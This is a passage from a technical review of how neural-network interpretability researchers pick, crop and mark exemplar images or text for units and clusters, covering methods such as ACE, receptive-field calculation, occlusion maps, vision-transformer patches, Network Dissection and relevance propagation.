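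The experiment measured which examples people chose but did not test whether learners did better with them. The participants also knew the category, whereas a researcher looking at a cluster is trying to identify it. A diverse set is risky for the researcher because the most distant members include any that k-means has misplaced. Still, the usual display of nearest neighbours resembles the sets these participants avoided when they could choose several examples. If the examples seem to fall into separate groups, the researcher can cluster them again, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) does with the top crops of a single neuron, and propose a name for each group.

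### Visual concepts

Wang and colleagues used both nearest and random examples to compare clusters with single channels, which they call filters. Their network was VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and they studied six kinds of vehicle. For cars, they proceeded as follows:

1. They cropped each photograph to the car and ran it through the network.
2. They sampled activation vectors from random positions in a layer with 512 channels, and scaled each vector to length 1.
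3. They ran k-means++ with *K* = 512 and then merged clusters, which left 176.
4. For each cluster, they looked up the image patches whose vectors lay nearest the centre.

Wang and colleagues displayed the six nearest patches above six random ones from the nearest 500. If only the top row looks coherent, it misrepresents the cluster. In most of their examples the two rows looked very similar. This was less true of single filters, even though they had picked those from the small fraction that seemed to correspond to object parts. They also averaged the 500 best patches, which produces a blurry image if the patches differ. The averages were sharper for clusters than for single filters.

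Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that about 70% of the clusters looked coherent, compared with 30% of the filters. They judged this themselves, without independent raters, so the exact figures don't mean much. The comparison also favours the clusters because they were fitted only to photographs of cars, while the filters come from a network that had to recognise 1,000 categories.

Their second test depended less on judgement. In a dataset with marked points on each car, they counted a detection whenever a patch's vector was close enough to the centre, and counted it as correct if the patch lay within 56 pixels of the marked point. Varying the threshold gives the *average precision*, which summarises precision across different levels of recall and therefore penalises missed instances. A classifier trained on the marked points served as an upper reference:

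| Point on the car | Best single filter | Best cluster | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Headlight | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Rear light | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Rear window | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Mean of all seven points | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

For each point, Wang and colleagues reported the highest-scoring filter and the highest-scoring cluster. This inflates both sets of scores, but it can hardly explain the clusters' advantage, since there were 512 filters to choose from and only 176 clusters. The advantage is modest and varies a lot by part. The best cluster worked very well for wheels but poorly for rear windows, where the best filter did slightly better.

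Without merging, increasing the number of clusters from 64 to 512 raised the mean only from 0.40 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues reported that scaling the vectors to length 1 mattered much more. They took this to mean that an activation vector's direction, rather than its length, carries the visual information. Scaling made almost no difference for single filters.

With a more detailed set of 35 labelled car parts, the clusters averaged 0.53 and the filters 0.36. These labels also showed that many of the other clusters responded to two or three parts that look alike, such as side windows and front windows. Others responded to backgrounds, including the sky behind aeroplanes and the tracks under trains. Many clusters were specific to one viewpoint, so a name such as "wheel" can be too broad even when every patch shown contains a wheel. In the deepest layer studied, the clusters looked looser,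 partly because the crops there include so much of the surroundings.

Wang and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, defines a concept's activation as a decreasing function of the distance to its centre. The cluster therefore has a value at every position, as a channel does, and its most typical examples are by definition its most activating ones.

### Image segments and the intruder test

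Wang and colleagues took their patches from a regular grid. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, first divided the images into irregular pieces that follow visible boundaries. Their method, ACE, finds concepts for one class of images at a time:

1. Take 50 photographs of the class and divide each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse segments can contain whole objects and the fine ones textures.
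2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, run it through the network, and record the activations of a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest each centre and discard the rest. Drop clusters that have few members or come from only a few photographs.
5. Score how important each remaining concept is to the class. The score is the share of the class's images for which a small shift of the activations towards the concept raises the network's score for the class.

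Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in the classifier Inception-V3 and tested the concepts it found on 30 people. In the first test, participants saw six images and had to find the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

In the second test, participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time, but agreed much less when asked to describe their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

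The 99% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fourth step keeps only the segments nearest each cluster's centre. Fifty photographs with 145 segments each yield about 7,250 segments. The 25 clusters keep at most 40 each, or 1,000 in total, so the method discards at least 86% of the segments before participants see any. An average cluster starts with 290 segments. If 200 showed wheels and 90 showed road, the 40 nearest the centre could all be wheels. Participants would then spot an intruder every time, but the test would not cover the road segments, which make up almost a third of the cluster.

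Ghorbani and colleagues trimmed the clusters to get clean examples for people to look at, which is sensible because a segment far from the centre may be a meaningless fragment. But with trimmed clusters, the test shows only that segments close together in the network's activation space also look alike to people, at least near the centres. Testing whether a whole cluster is coherent would require drawing examples at random from all its original members.

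An intruder is also easier to find when it looks unlike the other examples, as a piece of sky does among five wheels. Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE sometimes splits what seems to be one concept, and found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces. An intruder from one of these clusters would have been much harder to find among examples from another.

Clusters can also be coherent without reflecting anything a network has learned. K-means applied to just the average colour of each segment would produce groups of blue sky and green grass that people could easily tell apart. To find out whether a network relies on a concept, researchers have to change something and observe the effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from validation images, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly before.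 For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

### Clusters of whole images

Another option is to describe each image by a single vector for the whole layer. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) reduces each channel's feature map to one or two numbers and divides by the channel's largest absolute value across the dataset, so that channels with large values don't dominate. It then groups the images with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions. This algorithm doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave images in sparse regions unassigned.

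Bäuerle and colleagues rank the exemplars by their persistence in the cluster rather than by distance to a centre. The most persistent images, which are shown first, are roughly those that remain members as the algorithm's density threshold rises. This suits clusters of irregular shape. The mean of a crescent, for example, lies in the empty space inside the curve, and the members nearest to it may not be in the densest part.

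The clusters depend on which statistics are used to summarise each feature map. In an early layer of Inception-V3, using each channel's maximum put images with artificial white backgrounds in the same cluster as images that merely had bright areas. Using the mean separated out the white-background images but split them among three clusters. Using both the mean and the standard deviation put most of them in one cluster. A viewer who named the clusters from their exemplars would choose different names in each case, although the network and the images are the same.

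In a small, informal study, eight machine-learning practitioners gave short titles to some of the clusters and mostly agreed. A late layer of another network had a cluster of pictures of people holding fish, and some of the output-layer clusters for kinds of fish also contained only such pictures. Bäuerle and colleagues checked the training images for one of these fish, the tench, and found that almost all of them show a person holding it. The network may therefore have learned the context along with the fish, or instead of it. Bäuerle and colleagues note that people can agree on a name that does not match what the network responds to.

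### Clusters in a language model

A 2026 experiment, described in a forum post, applied k-means to activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experimenter recorded nearly 25 million activation vectors at one layer, for the tokens of 50,000 documents. After subtracting the mean and scaling each vector to length 1, the experimenter divided a sample of a million vectors into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. The first 64 already included groups such as nouns, place names and drug codes.

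A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged coherence. In each of 500 trials per setting, it compared two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token marked in each snippet. The real set contained the 20 snippets nearest the centre of one cluster, and the decoy set contained one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge picked the real set about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. Guessing would give 50%.

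This does not show that clusters are more coherent than autoencoder features, because the cluster snippets were selected much more strictly. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the 20 shown were the top 0.01%. Each of the autoencoder's 65,536 features had about 39 candidates, so the 20 shown were roughly the top half and included many weak activations. The experimenter gives this difference as a likely explanation for the result. A fairer comparison would show the same fraction of candidates for each, or draw the snippets at random from all candidates.

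The test shows that snippets very close to a centre share something a language model can recognise. The judge didn't have to describe what they shared or predict which other tokens belong to the cluster. The decoys were also easy to spot, since each one mixed 20 different clusters. For example, the marked tokens in the real set might all be prepositions, while those in the decoy had nothing obvious in common.

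The experimenter also replaced the activation vector of a prompt's last token with one pointing in the direction of a cluster's centre. The model then continued a prompt ending in "import java" as if it had ended in "import org", which fitted that cluster's exemplars. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction, but the post gives only two such examples.

Some of the smaller clusters are hard to name accurately. Separate clusters contain the word "in" after a verb, in medical texts, and at the start of a sentence. A viewer who saw exemplars from only one of these might well call it "the word *in*" and miss what sets it apart. Rumbelow expects this in general because two vectors are close when they agree on whatever contributes most to them, so large clusters form around the strongest property and smaller ones divide it by weaker properties. Colour words in French and English,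 for example, might first form one cluster for each colour, and then one for each colour in each language. They would never form a single cluster for "French". Labels based on what a cluster's members share tend to describe the strongest property, so Rumbelow suggests also comparing each cluster with its neighbours.

### Exemplars for a group of units

A cluster of units, unlike a cluster of activation vectors, has no centre among the inputs. The researcher can show the top examples of each unit separately, or combine the activations into one score and rank the inputs by it. If the score is a plain sum, examples of a single unit can fill the display. Suppose three units have highest activations in the dataset of 30, 10 and 10. One photograph activates them at 30, 0 and 0, and another at 8, 8 and 8. The first has the higher sum, 30 against 24. If the researcher divides each activation by that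 unit's maximum before summing, the second photograph scores higher, 1.87 against 1. The second also ranks higher if the score is the lowest of the three activations, which is high only when every unit responds.

Hod and colleagues instead generated a synthetic image for each group, optimised to maximise the sum of the units' absolute activations, measured before negative values are set to zero. A high score suggests that the units respond to related features, because one image can drive them all. However, negative values count as much as positive ones, so the image may suppress some of the units. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the groups based on correlated activations scored about twice as high as random groups. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the real groups scored only about 9% to 16% higher than random groups. Hod and colleagues present the method as a way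 to find groups worth studying, but it does not identify what a group does.

Other methods begin with the meanings of individual units. *NeurFlow* (2025), which allows for polysemantic neurons, groups neurons that share similar sets of visual features, then finds a concept for each group. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) groups neurons by how similar their text descriptions are. In a network for aerial images, the larger groups tended to have clear meanings, while the smaller ones often had vague or irrelevant descriptions. This method depends on accurate descriptions, because two neurons with the same wrong label will end up in the same group. *NeuronEye* displays the top patches of each sparse-autoencoder feature separately, with the inactive regions masked. It also produces one activation map for each group of features, showing where in an image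 the group is active.

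## Cropping the image to the receptive field

To crop an exemplar, the researcher has to trace its grid position back to a region of the photograph. In a convolutional network, simple arithmetic gives the largest region that can affect the activation at that position, but the researcher has to measure how much of that region actually affects it. The size of the crop influences what viewers think the unit responds to.

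### From a grid position to a square of pixels

The arithmetic uses two numbers per layer. The width $r_l$ is the side, in pixels, of the square that can affect one position in layer *l*. The step $j_l$ is the distance in pixels between the squares of two neighbouring positions. Both are 1 for the photograph itself. If layer *l* has filters of width $k_l$ and shifts them by $s_l$ positions at a time (its *stride*), then

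$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,j_{l-1}\qquad\qquad j_l=j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

A filter of width $k_l$ covers $k_l$ neighbouring positions in the layer below. One of them contributes a square of width $r_{l-1}$, and each of the others widens it by one step. For the toy network, this gives receptive fields 5, 9 and 17 pixels wide.

AlexNet has eight such layers before its fully connected ones. Three are pooling layers, which keep only the highest value in each small window, and the recursion treats the window as a filter:

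| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Step | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 163 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 32 | 195 |

At pool2, for example, the receptive field is 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 pixels wide. Most of the growth in later layers comes from the strides in the early layers. By conv3, a filter only three positions wide adds 32 pixels.

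*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) also works out where the square lies. Most networks surround each grid with zeros before applying a filter, so that the grid doesn't shrink, and this *padding* moves the squares outwards. At pool5 in AlexNet, the padding adds up to 64 pixels, so the square for position *i* starts at pixel column 32*i* − 64. AlexNet's input is 227 pixels wide and pool5 has six positions along each side, numbered 0 to 5. The square for position 0 runs from column −64 to column 130. Only positions 2 and 3 in each direction have squares that fit inside the photograph, so only 4 of the grid's 36 positions do. At a corner position, real pixels fill 45% of the square.

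When a crop extends past the edge of the image, the researcher can fill the missing part with a plain colour, cut the crop short, or slide it inwards. Sliding produces a full square but moves the unit's position away from the middle, where viewers tend to look.

Pixels near the edge also have less influence on later layers. In *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues count how often a 3 × 3 filter covers each pixel. Without padding, it covers an interior pixel nine times and a corner pixel once. Padding the image with a border of zeros raises the corner pixel's count to four, but the gap widens with each further layer.

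In deeper networks, the theoretical receptive field is no longer useful for cropping because it can cover the whole picture. Araujo and colleagues list widths of 483 pixels for a version of ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-V3, both much larger than the photographs these networks usually receive.

### Why the full square is usually too large

Even when the square fits inside the photograph, its pixels do not all count equally. Take three layers with filters of width 3 and stride 1, and look at a single row of pixels. A unit in the third layer has a receptive field of seven pixels. The number of routes from each pixel to the unit is

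$$1,\;3,\;6,\;7,\;6,\;3,\;1$$

In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes to the unit and a corner pixel has one.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this into a theory. They measured a pixel's influence by the derivative $\partial y/\partial x_{ij}$, which is how fast the unit's value *y* changes as the pixel at (*i*, *j*) changes slightly. The *effective receptive field* is the region where this influence is not negligible. In a network of *n* layers with equal weights, stride 1 and no non-linear steps, the derivative is proportional to the number of routes. As *n* grows, its profile approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

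$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With filters of width 3 and 20 layers, the theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide and σ is about 3.7 pixels. The band within 2σ of the center is about 15 pixels wide, or 36% of the theoretical width. With 80 layers, the theoretical width is 161 pixels and the band is about 29 pixels wide, or 18%. Quadrupling the number of layers therefore doubles the effective width but halves its share of the theoretical width.

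In simulations with up to dozens of layers, the effective width grew roughly as $n^{0.56}$, close to the predicted $n^{0.5}$. The derivation requires either positive weights that are the same in every layer or random weights with comparable variances, and trained networks meet neither condition. Luo and colleagues found that training enlarges the effective field. In a network that labels the parts of street scenes, training increased the effective diameter from about 100 pixels to about 150, while the theoretical width was 505. Strides also enlarge the effective field, and connections that skip layers shrink it.

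The derivative also has a limitation for making exemplars. It measures the effect of tiny changes, and researchers usually average it over many inputs to get a smooth picture. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), for instance, sums the positive derivatives over a large set of images. The result describes how a unit draws on its surroundings in general, but a crop needs to show what activated the unit in one particular photograph, which may be a small object far from the middle of the square.

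### Measuring the region with occluders

Zhou and colleagues measured the region directly by covering parts of the image, before they asked anyone to name the units. For each unit, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took the images with the highest activations.
2. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels covering a different place. Neighbouring places were 3 pixels apart.
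3. They ran every copy through the network and recorded how far the unit's activation differed from its value on the original. Plotting these differences by place gave a *discrepancy map* for the image.
4. They shifted each map so that the position of the unit's highest activation lay in the middle, and averaged the maps.

The averaged map is the unit's empirical receptive field. Treating it as a square, they obtained these average widths for the scene network:

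| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width | Share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 88% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 31% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 28% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 14% |

The network trained on objects gave almost the same widths, including 70.3 pixels at pool5. The shrinking share fits the theory of the effective receptive field, although AlexNet is far from the idealised network in the proof. For a pool5 channel, the full 195-pixel square covers about seven times the measured area.

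The average width at pool5 was 72 pixels, with a spread of 20 pixels on either side, so a 72-pixel crop is too small for some channels and too large for others. Averaging the maps is also suitable only if a channel uses a similar region in every photograph. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, instead made a separate map for each image. They had trained a network so that individual directions in one layer lined up with labelled concepts such as "horse" and "person", and they covered the images with patches of 32 × 32 pixels at a stride of 5. The regions differed by image and by concept, and tended to be larger for a concept's top images. In one photograph of a book and a person, the maps for the two concepts highlighted different regions.

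The size of the occluder also affects the result. A patch of 11 pixels reduces the activation as soon as it overlaps the edge of the important region, so the map blurs the region outwards. If a channel responds to a wheel's rim, a small patch that hides a tenth of the rim may barely change the activation, and the map will show little anywhere along the rim. A larger patch hides more but gives a coarser map. The patch can also add something new, such as a sharp corner, that activates the unit by itself.

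### What crop size does to the apparent meaning

Wang and colleagues' visual concepts show how much difference the crop can make. Their clusters looked looser in the deepest layer they studied. In their network, VGG-16, the recursion gives a receptive field of 100 pixels at the layer they used for most tests and 212 pixels at the deepest one. They had scaled each cropped vehicle to 224 pixels on its shorter side, so a "patch" from the deepest layer was almost as wide as the shorter side of the whole picture. Even if every vector in a cluster came from a headlight, the viewer saw most of a car.

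Wang and colleagues suspected that the full crops made the patches look less alike than they should. They ran the activations backwards through the network, as Zeiler and Fergus had done, and kept only the pixels with a strong response. The patches looked more alike in these smaller regions. This supports their explanation, but they judged the similarity by eye, and small pieces of any picture can differ in fewer ways than large ones. A fair control would shrink the crops of randomly chosen patches by the same amount and check whether they also look more alike.

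A crop that is too large can lead the viewer to name the surroundings. Suppose a channel responds to wheels about 60 pixels across. In 195-pixel crops, nearly all of its top examples will show most of a vehicle on a road, and "car" or "street" will seem as good a name as "wheel". The problem gets worse when the surroundings vary less than the object. For example, a viewer may label a channel that responds to fishing boats "water", because the water looks much the same in every crop while the boats differ.

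A crop that is too small hides context that affects the activation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature for roaring faces that activates on an open mouth only when eyes and a nose are also present. A viewer who saw only tight crops of mouths would call it "open mouth" and wrongly expect it to activate on a yawning cartoon with no eyes.

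The two errors are hard to tell apart from the crops alone, because both produce sets that look coherent. Tight crops tend to look more coherent, so choosing the crop size that makes the exemplars match best favours crops that are too small. It is safer to set the size from a measurement on the network before looking for a common theme.

### Feeding the crop back to the network

One such measurement is to run the crop through the network and compare the unit's activation with its value on the full photograph. If a channel reaches 20 on the photograph, 19 on a 72-pixel crop and 6 on a 40-pixel crop, the 40-pixel crop has lost something important. A unit may also respond more strongly once its surroundings are removed, like the cell in which Hubel and Wiesel found inhibiting flanks. In that case the missing context was relevant even though the crop passes the test.

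A high activation shows that the crop is large enough to contain what the channel responds to, but the crop may also contain more than that. For example, a crop of a whole car activates a wheel channel. To remove the excess, the researcher can shrink the crop in steps and keep the last crop before the activation drops.

The full theoretical square passes automatically. If it lies inside the photograph, a researcher can run the 195-pixel crop through AlexNet's convolutional layers at its original size. This produces a 5 × 5 grid at pool5, and the middle position has exactly the same activation as before, because no pixel that could affect it is missing. The test becomes informative only for smaller crops, and these are unusual inputs however the researcher presents them:

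- Enlarging a 72-pixel crop to 227 pixels makes everything in it about three times bigger. A 60-pixel wheel becomes 189 pixels across, and the channel may not respond to wheels of that size.
- Placing the crop on a grey background preserves its size but surrounds it with four straight edges and a blank area, a combination that the network probably never met in training.

A low activation can therefore mean that the crop lacks necessary context or that the input is strange. Trying several backgrounds and running other crops of the same size from the same photograph both help to distinguish these explanations. If the chosen crop produces an activation of 12 on every background and the others produce almost none, it probably contains most of what the unit responds to, even though 12 is well below the original 20.

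Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, applied a version of this check to whole explanations. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they extracted six directions in a hidden layer that supported the class. They stacked the best-matching crop for each direction into one tall image and tested whether the network assigned it to that class. A ResNet-50 did so for 94.1% of the classes when the crops were based on its last convolutional layer.

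That figure could be high simply because the crops came from photographs of the class. They therefore repeated the test using only crops from photographs that the network had assigned to other classes, and the success rate was still 71.0%. In one case, the network classified the stack of crops as a basketball, although it had classified the pictures they came from as a balloon, a racket, a rugby ball, a wooden spoon and, twice, a volleyball. With crops based on an earlier layer, the success rates in the two tests were only 56.3% and 30.0%.

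The failures are also useful. The six crops for the Alaskan Malamute look like a reasonable set of pictures of that breed, but the network gave the stack a probability of 0.14 for Malamute and 0.37 for Eskimo dog, so the crops explained a more generic dog than the Malamute.

This test checks only the final classification, and five good crops could make up for a bad one, so it doesn't show whether each crop activates its own direction. The crop size is also somewhat arbitrary. Herdt and Otero Baguer averaged neighbouring positions in the hidden layer, divided the image into a matching grid of equal cells, and cut out one cell. This gave crops of 74 pixels for the last convolutional layer and 32 pixels for the earlier one. Nobody measured whether these sizes match the region that affects the activation. If the crops were too small, that may explain some of the failures.

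### Vision transformers

Vision transformers compute one vector for each patch of the image. With a common setup that *Thicker and Quicker* (2025) describes, an image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 × 16. To each patch's vector the network adds a second one that encodes the patch's position. Most networks also include an extra vector, the *CLS token*, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the image as a whole. Then comes *attention*, in which every vector takes in information from all the others. In simplified form, the vector $z_i$ at position *i* becomes

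$$z_i'=z_i+\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,V z_j$$

Here *V* is a learned matrix, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 over all positions *j*. The network computes these weights from the vectors, so they change from image to image. After one such step, every pixel can affect every position, so the theoretical receptive field is the whole image.

Deep convolutional networks have a similar problem, but their architecture still gives nearby pixels more influence, whereas attention has no built-in bias toward them. The vector at position *i* initially describes patch *i*, but in later layers it may contain information from anywhere in the image, so cropping to patch *i* to explain a high activation there is a convention.

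The convention works better in some layers than in others. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recommends it for sparse autoencoder features in early layers. These features are often active on only a few patches, sometimes just one, so whole images reveal almost nothing about them. The patches have exchanged little information by that stage, so the patch itself is a plausible explanation.

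In later layers, some patch vectors no longer describe their own patch. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) discusses how networks reuse these vectors to store information about the whole image, losing local detail as a result. The patches involved are often plain background, so if one of them produces a feature's highest activation, the exemplar will be a square of sky or wall. One remedy is to add *registers*, extra vectors like the CLS token that give the network another place to store global information. Registers make the maps over the patches less noisy, but *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that clean maps can still be uninformative if the network's summary of the image draws mainly on the registers.

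*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) tests whether an activation stays with its patch. The test uses two crops of one image, the second offset from the first by exactly one patch to the right and down. With a grid of 14 × 14 patches, the crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. Only the grid positions of these patches and the strip of picture along the edges differ between the crops. If a feature depends on the content of a patch, its activation should move with that content.

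They applied the test to three versions of CLIP, an image encoder that learned to match pictures with captions. They compared maps using the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance the weight in one map would have to move to turn it into the other. For the smallest network, they first looked at how strongly the CLS token used each patch. The distance averaged 2.5 patches among ordinary patches and 5.4 among patches with exceptionally long vectors, which earlier research had linked to global information. The grid was only 13 patches wide.

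Ro and colleagues then gave each sparse-autoencoder feature a *Contextual Dependency Score*, which is the same distance between the feature's two activation maps, averaged over its five most-activating images and divided by the length of the grid's diagonal. Most features had low scores, but smaller groups had clearly higher ones. When a feature's score is high, the position of its peak depends mostly on how the image happens to be framed, so a crop taken there explains very little.

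A low score is weaker evidence that the crop is right, because the two images share most of their content, including most of the context. For example, a feature might peak on a dog's face only when there is a lead elsewhere in the picture. Both images would contain the lead, so the peak would stay on the face and the score would be low. A crop of the face would still leave out the lead, which the feature also depends on.

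Han and colleagues look for that context by estimating how much each patch of the input contributed to the activation. They also worked with a version of CLIP, and one of their examples is a feature they call "Despair". In one image its activation peaks on a patch of floor in the background, so a crop there would show the floor, but the estimate points to some spilled pills. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

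To check these estimates, they started from a blank image and inserted the original patches one at a time, starting with the most important. The activation recovered much faster when they ordered the patches by estimated contribution than when they ordered them by the feature's own activation at each patch. This held across the layers they tested, though the advantage was modest for features whose peaks did match their meaning. A blank image with a few patches is as unusual an input as a crop on a grey background, but both orderings had this same disadvantage.

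They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose peaks lay away from the patches that drove them. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, at about 14%. With 100 features, chance alone could shift that figure by about seven percentage points either way, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective. If the figure is right, a crop at the peak is in roughly the right place for most features, even late in this network. The exceptions tend to be abstract, such as "three" or "knight in armour", which a single patch of 14 × 14 pixels could hardly show, wherever it was cropped.

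## Boxes, masks and heat maps on the whole image

The researcher can show the whole photograph and mark the part that activated the unit, instead of cutting that part out. The surroundings stay visible, so a viewer can see that a marked mouth belongs to a face. A *heat map* colours every pixel by a score. A *mask* keeps the pixels that score above a threshold and blacks out the others, and a *box* is the smallest rectangle around the pixels that the mask keeps.

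Boxes are the least precise of these marks. A round wheel fills 79% of its box, but a diagonal broom handle fills very little of its own. If the mask has two separate parts, one box around both also includes whatever lies between them. Even a closely drawn mark can be in the wrong place, depending on how the researcher scored the pixels.

### Enlarging the feature map

The channel's activations are the easiest scores to get. *Network Dissection* (2017) stretches the feature map to the size of the image, placing each value at the centre of its receptive field and filling the gaps with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. It then keeps the pixels above a threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed across the whole dataset. In the toy network, 3,200 of channel 20's 640,000 values would exceed this threshold, or about one for every three photographs, so many photographs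 would have no mask. If the researcher instead sets the threshold at half of each image's maximum activation, even an image that barely activates the channel gets a mask.

A mask of this kind shows where the channel is active, but viewers easily take it to show which pixels caused the activation. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, but each depends on a square of the image 163 pixels wide. Suppose one position has an activation of 20 and its neighbours have zero. Along a line through the peak, the mask is 16 pixels wide at a threshold of 10 and 24 pixels wide at a threshold of 5, whatever the size of the object.

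*Network Dissection* also uses the masks to name channels automatically. It compares them with outlines that people have drawn around labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, and measures the overlap:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels in both the mask and the outline}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

A later version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), counts a channel as a detector if this score exceeds 0.04. For two regions of equal size, that means an overlap of just under 8%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. The cut-off is low partly because the masks cover only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 12.5% of all pixels, even masks that lie entirely inside it score just 0.04. The 2017 version also reports that changing the cut-off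 alters the number of detectors but not how networks rank. This supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any single channel's name. The name must also come from the list of labelled concepts, so a channel that responds to something missing from the list scores poorly.

People can name what a channel detects instead. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) enlarged and thresholded each channel's feature maps to mark regions on its top-activating images, so that experts could look for what those regions had in common.

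### Tracing the activation back to the pixels

Two other methods start from the activation and work backwards through the layers. Zeiler and Fergus made the second pictures in their display by projecting the activation back to the pixels. They set every other activation in the layer to zero, multiplied the remaining one by the unit's weights to spread it over the layer below, and replaced negative results with zero. They repeated the last two steps for each layer below. At each pooling layer, they put each value back at the position that had held the maximum.

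*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, divides the value according to how much each input contributed. Unit *j* receives inputs $a_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$, so each input contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$, and these contributions add up to $z_j$. If the unit's relevance is $R_j$, input *i* receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Suppose a unit has four inputs and a value of 8, which is also its relevance. One step backwards gives these results:

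| Input | Activation × weight | Projection | LRP, basic rule | LRP, positive contributions only | LRP, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 16 | 6 | 4.8 | 2 |
| B | 4 × 1 = 4 | 8 | 4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| C | 2 × −1 = −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 × 2 = 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Projection gives input D as much as A, even though D was inactive and contributed nothing, because this step uses only the weights. A projected picture can therefore contain patterns that the unit would respond to but that did not produce this activation. The positions of the maxima also come from the photograph, so some of its layout gets into the picture whatever the weights are. A researcher can find out how much by repeating the projection with random weights.

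The basic LRP rule leaves D at zero and keeps the total at 8, but it becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 6 and −5.9, the two inputs receive 60 and −59 times the unit's relevance. Researchers therefore often use other rules, which share out the same 8 differently, as the last two columns show. A pixel's colour on the heat map depends on the rule as well as the network, and it does not measure how far the activation would fall if someone changed that pixel.

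### Relevance through one channel

An LRP map for a whole classification adds together what every channel contributed. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show that maps for different species of bird nearly all highlight the head or upper body. A viewer can't tell whether the network used the colour of the head, the shape of the beak or something else. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) separates the map by channel:

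1. Run the image through the network and record all activations.
2. Start with the score of one class, such as "dog", and pass it backwards as relevance until it reaches the layer that contains the chosen channel.
3. Set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero.
4. Pass what remains down to the pixels.

Step 3 adds one factor to the LRP formula:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j$$

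Here $m_j$ is 1 if *j* belongs to the chosen channel and 0 if it belongs to another channel in that layer. In all other layers, $m_j$ is 1. The rules preserve the total, so the scores on the finished map add up to the channel's relevance for "dog", and the researcher can compare channels by these totals.

A channel can contribute more in total than another but stand out less on a heat map. In one photograph of a dog, a channel for fur contributed more than a channel for eyes, but the eye stood out on the combined map because its relevance fell on far fewer pixels. For example, a total relevance of 30 spread over 3,000 pixels of fur would average 0.01 per pixel, while a total of 10 spread over 200 pixels of eye would average 0.05.

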